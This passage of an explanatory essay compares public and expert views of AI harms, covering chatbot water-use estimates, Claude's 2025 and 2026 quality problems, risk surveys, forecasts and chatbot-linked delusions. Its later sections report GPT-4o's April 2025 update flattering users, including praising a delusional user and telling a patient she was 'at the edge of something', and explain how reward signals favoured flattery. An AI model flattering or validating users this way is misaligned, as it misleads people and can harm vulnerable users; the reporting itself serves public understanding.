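Google's figure leaves out the water used by power stations. At the American average of 3.142 litres per kWh, a 0.24 Wh reply uses another 0.75 ml, which brings the total to about 1 ml. That is a fifteenth of Ren's newer estimate. Most of the remaining gap comes from energy use, since Ren's figure implies roughly 3 Wh per reply, about ten times what Google and OpenAI report.

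Part of this may come from Google's use of the median. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a few very long prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and pull up the average. If nine prompts in ten used 0.26 ml of water and the tenth used 10 ml, the median would be 0.26 ml and the average 1.2 ml. The median better describes a typical prompt, but calculating how much water a billion prompts use requires the average.

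People also disagree about which water to count. Masley says about half of the water that American power generation consumes evaporates from lakes and rivers behind dams, and would evaporate whether or not anyone used a chatbot. Ren told a science writers' meeting in November 2025 that the published numbers can all be correct in their own context but that comparing them directly is not meaningful, according to CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*.

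Executives have also exploited the ambiguity. Altman has said that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*. At his figure of 0.32 ml per query, that is about 12 litres. But if his figure covers only cooling, it leaves out most of the water each query uses, and including the water used by power stations would cut the number of queries per almond to about 8,500.

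People are right that chatbots consume water, but the popular figure is about 35 times Ren's newer estimate and about 500 times Google's, even with water used at power stations added. They are also partly right that the water cools computers, but most of the water in the original estimate evaporated at power stations.

The amount of water matters to anyone who wants to act on the belief. Sentient, a news site focused on the harms of animal farming, puts the water needed for a kilogram of beef at 925 litres, excluding rain. At 15 ml a reply, nearly 62,000 chatbot replies would use the same amount.

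### Towns that are short of water

Data centres may strain water supplies even if the estimate of water used per reply is wrong. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Ren co-wrote, projects that American data centres will withdraw only 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that public systems supply in 2030. But they withdraw much of it on the hottest days, when everyone else also needs more. A data centre's highest daily use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. One that averages 100,000 gallons a day may therefore need a million gallons a day during a heatwave, and the town has to build pipes and treatment plants that can supply that much.

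A data centre in Newton County, Georgia, asked for six million gallons of water a day, which could have used up the county's spare supply. An official said, "we just don't have the water". According to a Bloomberg count cited by CASW, more than two-thirds of the American data centres built since 2022 are in places where demand for water already exceeds supply.

These facts do not support the claim that each email uses a bottle of water. A town's water shortage depends on where a company builds, how it cools its servers and how much spare capacity the water system has. Someone who opposes a local data centre because of the email claim may be right about the data centre even if the claim is wrong. Correcting the email figure should not end the argument about the data centre, though companies would benefit if it did.

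### Claude in August and September 2025

The complaints about Claude differ from the bottle claim because users had direct evidence. In early August 2025, some of them began to report worse answers. Anthropic at first could not distinguish these reports from the usual grumbling, and it opened an investigation in late August as they persisted. On September 17 it published a postmortem that traced the decline to three faults in the systems that run its models:

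- From August 5, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.
- From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers made Claude occasionally choose words or characters that did not belong. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer, or obvious errors in computer code.
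- Also on August 25, Anthropic changed how Claude picks its next word. This exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips, and the system sometimes discarded the most likely word.

The company said its tests did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints looked random. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect the increase with a change made that day.

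Testing was so difficult partly because misrouting had a small effect on the overall success rate. If Claude normally completes 90% of tasks and a misrouted request succeeds only 60% of the time, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers overall success by 0.8% × 30 points, or about a quarter of a point. A test of 1,000 tasks has a margin of error of nearly two points, so it would almost certainly miss the drop.

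Some users, however, would easily notice the bad answers, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to keep being sent there. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted. One user could therefore get many bad answers in a week while a colleague saw nothing wrong, and both could report their experience accurately.

Users' explanations were less accurate than their observations. A common theory was that Anthropic weakened Claude when demand was high. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The theory had some basis, since a change in how Anthropic handled traffic did make one fault worse, but the company says this was accidental. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's motives, but its postmortem gave detailed dates and mechanisms, which makes the denial more credible.

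### Claude in March and April 2026

The second round of complaints also led to an admission, but this time one of the three causes was deliberate. Anthropic had lowered the default for reasoning on March 4.

Users had described the symptoms well. One would expect shortcuts and mistakes on long tasks from a program that reasons less and, because of a bug, loses its earlier reasoning. Laurenzo's analysis also fits this explanation. Until Anthropic reproduced the problem, the complaints were better evidence of it than the company's measurements.

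Users were closer to the truth about the cause than in 2025. Those who said Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose were right that the company had chosen to reduce Claude's reasoning, knowing this could affect quality. They had less support for the further claim that Anthropic was short of computing power.

That motive is hard to tell apart from the one Anthropic gave, because less reasoning saves time, customers' tokens and the company's computing power. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, which it would have been less likely to do if it were desperately short of chips. This is weak evidence against the users' theory, and capacity may still have played a part.

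### When an investigation finds little

Complaints of this kind do not always reflect a large fault. In the autumn of 2025, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also said that it had deteriorated. OpenAI investigated and reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that it had found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

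OpenAI also found that Codex did worse in sessions so long that the program had to summarise its earlier work repeatedly, and that such sessions were becoming more common. Part of the decline may therefore have come from longer sessions rather than a change in the model. Users were right that some of their sessions had got worse, but the evidence for a general decline was weak. As with Anthropic, the investigators worked for the company that users were accusing.

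Some users will sincerely complain that a product has got worse even if it never changes. Suppose a million people each give a coding agent 20 tasks a week and it fails at one task in ten. A typical user sees two failures a week. By chance alone, about 4.3% of users, or 43,000 people, will see five or more in any given week and have good reason to think something has broken. If a few hundred of them post about it, their stories will look much like those of Claude's users in August 2025.

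A sudden rise in complaints is better evidence of a real fault than the complaints alone, especially when it follows a software change. The type of symptom also matters, because while thousands of users could each have a bad week by chance, chance would not explain Thai characters in English answers.

### Which faults people recognise

Users could see Claude's mistakes but not water evaporating at a power station, and a Carnegie Mellon University survey suggests that this difference in visibility matters for AI faults more generally. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 American adults, nearly all in August 2025. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 types of failure, and based many on reported incidents. In one scenario, a cook asks for nut-free recipes and gets one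 that contains a cereal with nuts.

Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only the situation and said what could go wrong. The others also read about the failure and judged how likely it was. Eight experts, seven of them students, checked whether each scenario illustrated the intended type of failure, but they did not rate any risks. For 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of the four experts who saw the scenario agreed that it did. The survey therefore shows which faults come to people's minds, but it does not compare their judgment of risk with experts' judgment.

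Of the participants asked what could go wrong, 26.7% mentioned hallucination, in which a chatbot presents made-up information as fact, and 27.8% mentioned poor-quality output. In an earlier question about AI's abilities, the figures were 15.3% and 10.5%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, or developers collecting and using data improperly, though both are common in reported incidents. Users can catch a made-up fact by looking it up, but they can't tell from a chatbot's answer whether its developer had permission to use its training text.

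People also made mistakes that made AI seem less risky. When participants explained their opinion of AI's abilities, 54.8% of the answers contained only praise, and one person called AI "non biased and fact based". When asked about AI's impact, 12.8% mentioned job losses and 11.6% mentioned environmental damage. Earlier surveys seldom found much concern about the environment, and Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain the change. That coverage included the bottle claim, but the survey did not ask where people's concerns came from.

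Among the participants, 93% had used a generative AI tool and 85% had used ChatGPT, which only 34% of American adults had used according to a Pew Research Center survey. The few participants who did not use AI raised data collection more often than users did, and one described the technology as built on theft. Some people may avoid chatbots because they object to how companies gather data, so a survey made up mostly of users may understate how many people have noticed the problem. The popularity of "Goodbye Meta AI" also shows that many people care about their data, even when they misunderstand how to protect it.

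Participants may also have been aware of faults they didn't mention. Most scenarios asked them to imagine themselves as the chatbot's user, which probably made them less likely to think of criminals or developers. Some recognised an upstream problem once they saw its effects. In one scenario, a person looking for fun places to visit receives a stranger's name, email address and phone number. Ten of the roughly 20 people who read that version identified the exposure of private information as a harm. Among those who read only that someone was looking for places to visit, the most common worry was wasted time.

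## What surveys show about public and expert judgments

Unlike the Carnegie Mellon survey, several others asked similar questions of both the public and people who work on AI. The two groups worry about many of the same harms but disagree widely about how much good AI will do. Most of these surveys were done in 2024 or earlier, so they record opinions about much weaker systems than today's.

### Similar worries, different hopes

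The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. The experts lived in the United States and had spoken or published at one of 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

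Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm, and the remaining third were unsure. Among people who took a side, 84% of the experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, so uncertainty does not explain the gap.

The groups were closer on some specific harms. These are the shares who said they were extremely or very concerned:

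| Harm | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |

Even on jobs, the gap between the public and experts depends on which jobs the question covers. Over 20 years, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in general. But about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers, and 62% of experts expected fewer for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Although the experts were more optimistic, 56% of them worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did about six in ten adults.

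Figures from Pew's 2024 survey still circulate as if they were new. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* takes its headline from Stanford University's latest annual AI report, which repeats Pew's finding that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London found a similar pattern in a larger and more international group. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024, reusing questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics had put to the British public in 2023. From a list of possible negative effects, both groups most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and less social contact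 among the researchers.

The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from around the world, while the public sample was made up of British residents surveyed a year earlier. However, researchers based in the UK did not differ much from the rest.

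Asking people to choose from a ready-made list may also make their worries look more alike than they are. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry in their own words, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 2.3% mentioned people losing skills. Pew asked Americans to describe AI's main risks in writing. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcast host Wiblin that many feared AI would erode human abilities such as curiosity and creative thinking, and that a notable share mentioned the films *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

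The most recent comparison, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), appeared in November 2026 and uses 2025 survey responses from 76 practitioners (academics and people in the AI industry) and 212 members of the public. Of the public, 83% said that AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. Among practitioners, 31% supported letting companies train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, compared with 4% of the public.

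These practitioners were much gloomier than Pew's experts, but that is weak evidence that expert opinion has become more negative since 2024. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European. With 76 people, the 46% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The public sample was also unusual, since 30% worked in technology.

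Averages can also hide people who see both sides. O’Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, published in 2025 by Luye Bao and colleagues, which sorted scientists and members of the public into types by how they rated risks and benefits:

| Type of attitude | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
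| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists thought AI carried both high risks and high benefits. If they had been asked only whether they were optimistic, many of them would have seemed unconcerned about risk.

### How each group trades risk against benefit

Experts might like AI more than the public does because they see less risk and more benefit in it, or because they weigh the same risks and benefits differently. Brauner and colleagues measured both. Their paper appeared in December 2024, so the data predate 2025. They surveyed 1,100 Germans, chosen to resemble the population, and 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "decides on medical treatments". The ratings covered likelihood, personal risk, usefulness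 and whether the development would be positive or negative overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the averages were:

| Rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall verdict | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The researchers then fitted an equation for each group that predicts a person's overall verdict from that person's ratings of risk and benefit:

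public verdict = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

expert verdict = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

The public gives risk about half the weight of benefit (0.361 against 0.703), and experts give it about a third (0.195 against 0.623). A ten-point rise in the risk rating is balanced by a rise in the benefit rating of about five points for the public and about three for experts. The first number in each equation is the verdict of someone who rates both risk and benefit as neutral. It is lower for experts, which offsets much of their lighter weight on risk.

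Suppose that a patient and an AI researcher consider software that chooses medical treatments, and both rate its risk at 80 and its benefit at 44. The equations give:

patient: −3.6 − 28.9 + 30.9 = −1.6

researcher: −10.1 − 15.6 + 27.4 = +1.7

The patient is slightly against the software and the researcher slightly in favour, although they agree about how risky and useful it is. These ratings were chosen to produce opposite verdicts, which differ by only about three points on a 200-point scale. If both had rated the risk at 60 and the benefit at 50, their verdicts would have been almost the same, at +9.9 and +9.4.

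Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's actual verdict of −19.7. Experts would therefore like AI about as little as the public does if they rated its risks and benefits the same way. The average gap in verdicts comes almost entirely from the different ratings. The difference in how the two groups weigh risks against benefits, which the paper emphasises, contributes very little.

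This is weaker evidence than it first appears that the public and experts weigh risk differently. But it does not mean they disagree only about facts, because rating how "useful" an AI judge or artist would be already involves values. The survey also included only 119 experts, so the weight they give to risk could plausibly be anywhere from about a seventh to a half of the weight they give to benefit.

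The ratings of single statements show the same thing. Experts and the public saw nearly the same risk in AI that "destroys many jobs" (46 and 49), but the experts' verdict was +3 and the public's −34, because the experts saw some benefit in it and the public did not. Experts thought it much more likely than the public did that AI would favour certain groups of people (+67 against +13), and much less likely that it would destroy humanity (−76 against −20). Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so gaps of less than about 25 points may be due to chance. The two groups' verdicts across all 71 statements had a correlation of 0.86, so they largely agreed on which developments were better or worse.

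Another survey found that AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts but disagreed about what to do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view of its own. The median researcher gave a 25% chance by 2034 and the median member of the public gave 30%, and the groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly. However, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 17% of the researchers. Similarly, 66% of the public thought governments should regulate AI subjective experience immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. Values probably explain part of this difference, though the public was also more likely to think that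 such systems would be dangerous to humanity.

### How much experts disagree with one another

Experts' views differ widely by gender and employer, which a single figure for all experts does not show. In the Pew survey, 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

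Experts who specialise in AI risk also disagree about which risks matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 of them between September and November 2025, asking each to pick from 24 risks the three that most concerned them for the next five years. Only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% picked power centralisation and 22.1% picked disinformation and influence. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

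The same experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments made no extra effort to prevent it. The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so two experts could both answer 20% while one imagined a pandemic and the other a wave of fraud that killed nobody. According to the study, the estimates should not be combined as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes would probably occur together. Combining the 18 estimates that way would give at least an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The experts also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

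Researchers also dispute whether surveys should ask for such probabilities. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey. In their own survey, only 3.4% of researchers who answered the open question named existential risk as their main worry.

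The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, the median answer to one version of the 2023 question, may still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. Answers about the single greatest worry are therefore weak evidence of how probable people think extinction is. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4.0% worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, 2.0% about superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% about humans losing their agency. With those answers included, the share could be as high as 10%, similar to the share for malicious use.

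Asking for probabilities can still create false precision, because someone who has never considered the question can type "5%" as easily as someone who has studied it for years, and both answers count equally in the average. But without numbers, a government cannot compare "quite worried" about extinction with "quite worried" about fraud. A survey can ask people for a probability, how confident they are in it, and their reasons for it.

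### Who answers, and who has a stake

Surveys of AI experts depend on whoever agrees to reply, and often few do:

| Survey | Date of survey | Experts | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | August–October 2024 | 1,013 | About 13% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 | 8% |
| Brauner and colleagues | Before December 2024 | 119 | About 26% |
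| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | September–November 2025 | 272 | 20% of those tracked |
| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | 76 | Unknown (open invitation) |

The 7.6% response rate for the University College London survey is generous because it counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses were about 4% of the 99,516 invitations.

A large sample does not fix this problem. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers are very worried about AI, and that 12% of them answer a survey, compared with 6% of the others. A third of the replies will come from worried researchers, whether the survey reaches a thousand people or a hundred thousand. The bias could just as easily run the other way if enthusiasts are more likely to reply.

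A low response rate does not prove that a survey is biased. Pew Research Center's public panel has a cumulative response rate of only 3%, counting everyone who declined to join or later left, but Pew can weight the answers to match the population's age, sex, education and other characteristics. Nobody has a reliable count of AI experts to weight against, so the expert figures describe only those who answered.

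The Pew data can partly test Rowe and Wright's objection about demographic differences. Judging from the published percentages, about three-quarters of Pew's experts appear to have been men, and men are more positive about AI. If half the experts had been women, about 50% of them would have expected a positive effect instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. The gap also remains within each sex. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected a positive effect, compared with 36% and 12% among women. Sex therefore explains little of the gap, although income, education and age may explain more.

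AI researchers are also judging their own field, which pays many of them well and makes their work important. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. About 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations named environmental harm as their main worry, and almost none in companies did. Self-interest could explain these differences, but people who enjoy working on a technology may also know more about its uses. Risk specialists, by contrast, may be unusually worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this about its own panel, whose members rated the severity only of risks in their own area.

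Neither kind of expert is necessarily well informed about ordinary users. Yam told Wiblin that nearly 80% of Pew's experts thought people in the United States interacted with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of adults said they did. Some of the difference arises because people do not always notice they are using AI, such as when software filters their email. But an expert who overestimates how much people use chatbots may also misjudge how many people chatbots could harm.

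### Whether expert forecasts are a sound yardstick

Comparing the public's fears with expert forecasts is useful only if the forecasts are accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025 with 339 experts, is the best source for comparing forecasts. Across 68 forecasts, the experts expected much faster progress in AI than the public did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's summary of the Stanford report. The public worries more about AI than experts do but expects slower progress.

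The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would, for instance, write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose it should answer 23%, even if she saw no chance that most of the panel would. After critics pointed this out, the Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The figure describes how experts expect their colleagues to vote, and it cannot be converted into a probability of rapid progress.

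Few forecasts about AI can be checked yet, and specialists had no clear advantage on the settled questions in the Institute's 2022 tournament. Forecasters have also been badly wrong about how fast AI would improve. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade before the date forecast in 2021 on the prediction website Metaculus.

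That error suggests that the public's forecasts of slower progress will be even less accurate than the experts', but it does not show that experts are better at judging harm. Someone may correctly predict when a model will win a mathematics contest and still be unable to predict how many people will lose their jobs or become dependent on a chatbot.

Forecasts can also change quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey that repeated a question the panel had answered in summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its own forecasts. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.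 Before that, even the one who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

A member of the public who said in early 2026 that AI would replace the best AI researchers in 2027 would have seemed alarmist even by the AI Futures Project's forecasts. By November the group's own forecasters thought it likely. The revised forecast could still be wrong, and its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one company. But the revision shows that a gap between public and expert opinion can close because experts change their minds. Comparisons with expert opinion therefore need a date, and whether the public exaggerates a risk depends on how accurate the expert forecast was at that time.

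### How safe the public wants AI to be

Even a perfect forecast of AI's risks would not settle how much risk is acceptable. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel, who also helped lead the study of 272 experts, argues for AI-specific regulation.

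The aviation figure is weak evidence by itself, since respondents could ask for safety without giving anything up, and few would say they wanted a technology to be more dangerous than flying. Other questions involved trade-offs. Eighty per cent said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

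These answers show what people say they would tolerate, not how large they think the risk is. The questions supplied the probabilities, so someone who thought the real risk was close to zero could still support the delay. People may also find it easier to give up benefits they have never had, such as a future cure, than they would if a relative were waiting for that cure.

Noetel estimates that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the aviation standard. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so this amounts to some 600,000 expected deaths a year. This figure averages a small chance of an enormous catastrophe over many years, rather than counting recorded deaths. It relies on forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100, which have the usual weaknesses of long-range forecasts. But even if the forecasters had overestimated the risk tenfold, AI would still be at least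 400 times riskier than the standard most respondents said they expected.

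## Whether informal warnings come before official recognition

Opinion surveys cannot show who first spoke about a particular harm. That requires the same dates for each case: the first expert hypothesis, the first public report by a non-expert, press coverage, the company's acknowledgment, scientific publication and official action. A hypothesis does not count as recognition, because an expert who says a harm may happen has not accepted that it has happened. Private complaints help show who knew what, but they are not public warnings.

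### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively. When asked in misspelled English about a user's IQ, it guessed 130 to 145, according to VentureBeat (2025). Users posted many examples on X and Reddit over the weekend. Some of these users, such as Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, were not laypeople. On Sunday night, April 27, Sam Altman wrote that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

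The acknowledgment came three days after the release, but the complaints began before the release. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published on April 22, described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes about ChatGPT's relentless cheerfulness and linked them to an update of March 27. The complaints therefore preceded the acknowledgment by at least five days, and possibly by as many as 31 if they began on the day of the March update.

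Experts had known about the general problem for much longer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Anthropic in which people sometimes preferred well-written flattery to correct answers. According to Crouse, OpenAI staff had told a reporter in February 2025 that they wanted to get rid of "empty praise". In April, users discovered that a known fault had become much worse.

Users had also helped to cause the sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several reward signals, then adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

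Some invented numbers show how this could happen without anyone intending it. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

honest answer: 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering answer: 0.5 + 0.4*w*

Training favors flattery once *w* exceeds 0.375, so a weight of 0.3 would make the model more honest and a weight of 0.45 would make it more flattering.

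User trials had the same weakness as the ratings. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of people, who seemed to like it. Its tests on prepared questions also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers.

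The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the update was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it because people in the trials came back more often. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, some employees had doubts before the public saw the update, so public warnings came before official recognition only because those doubts stayed inside the company.

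People noticed the model's flattery through posts rather than ratings because someone rating a reply judges a single compliment in private and may enjoy it, while a stranger reading a screenshot of it isn't the one being flattered. People who compare screenshots can also see that the model tells everyone they are exceptional.

Posts can also mislead. In one of the most alarming examples, ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals coming through the walls. VentureBeat calls this an example prompt and attributes it to an account that often criticises AI, while Georgetown Law retells it as a reported case. The exchange is good evidence that the model would give a delusional person this answer, but not that any patient received it.

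The problem also continued after OpenAI acknowledged it. The March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder, and Reddit users had been complaining about it before April 24. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

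In August 2023, almost two years before the public raised the danger, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had tried ChatGPT himself and had what he called a gut feeling, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. Nobody had verified a case (Dolan, 2025, *ChatGPT psychosis?*), so he made up examples, such as a person who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

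The earliest lay reports were private. Users and especially relatives wrote to Østergaard. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the same month someone complained about a son's delusional breakdown to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. OpenAI and the FTC therefore both had reports before the subject became public.

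It became public through Reddit, where a 27-year-old teacher posted a thread titled "Chatgpt induced psychosis" around the start of May. She said her partner believed the chatbot gave him the answers to the universe, and many people replied with similar stories about people close to them. Rolling Stone covered the thread on May 4, in an article that Mind Matters quotes, and the technology site Futurism followed with Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*.

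On May 20 the OECD's incident monitor listed the reports as an AI incident, titled *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns*. An AI system wrote the entry, the OECD does not present it as its own view, and the evidence it cites is the Reddit posts and the Rolling Stone article, so the listing does not officially confirm the reports. By then the same anecdotes had appeared in four places, but no clinician had published an examination of a patient.

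The anecdotes drew attention to the earlier expert warning. Monthly views of Østergaard's editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June, according to Dolan. About three months after the thread, OpenAI acknowledged that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency" (Euronews, *OpenAI adds mental health safeguards to ChatGPT*, August 5, 2025). In December, dozens of American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers.

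By then OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) had estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

OpenAI warns that estimates of such rare events depend heavily on how it measures them. Suppose 50 users in 100,000 showed signs and a detector found 45 of them. If it also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, or about 50 people, more than half of its 95 alerts would be false. The estimate also does not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people have schizophrenia, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic for other reasons.

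Clinical evidence about individuals appeared in late 2025. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She was badly short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant when she asked GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot at first told her that it could not replace him. After a sleepless night of questions, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". She was admitted to a psychiatric hospital within hours and recovered with medication.

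Her delusions returned three months later, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. This time she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot helped form the first delusion, but the relapse suggests that her other risk factors could have been enough on their own.

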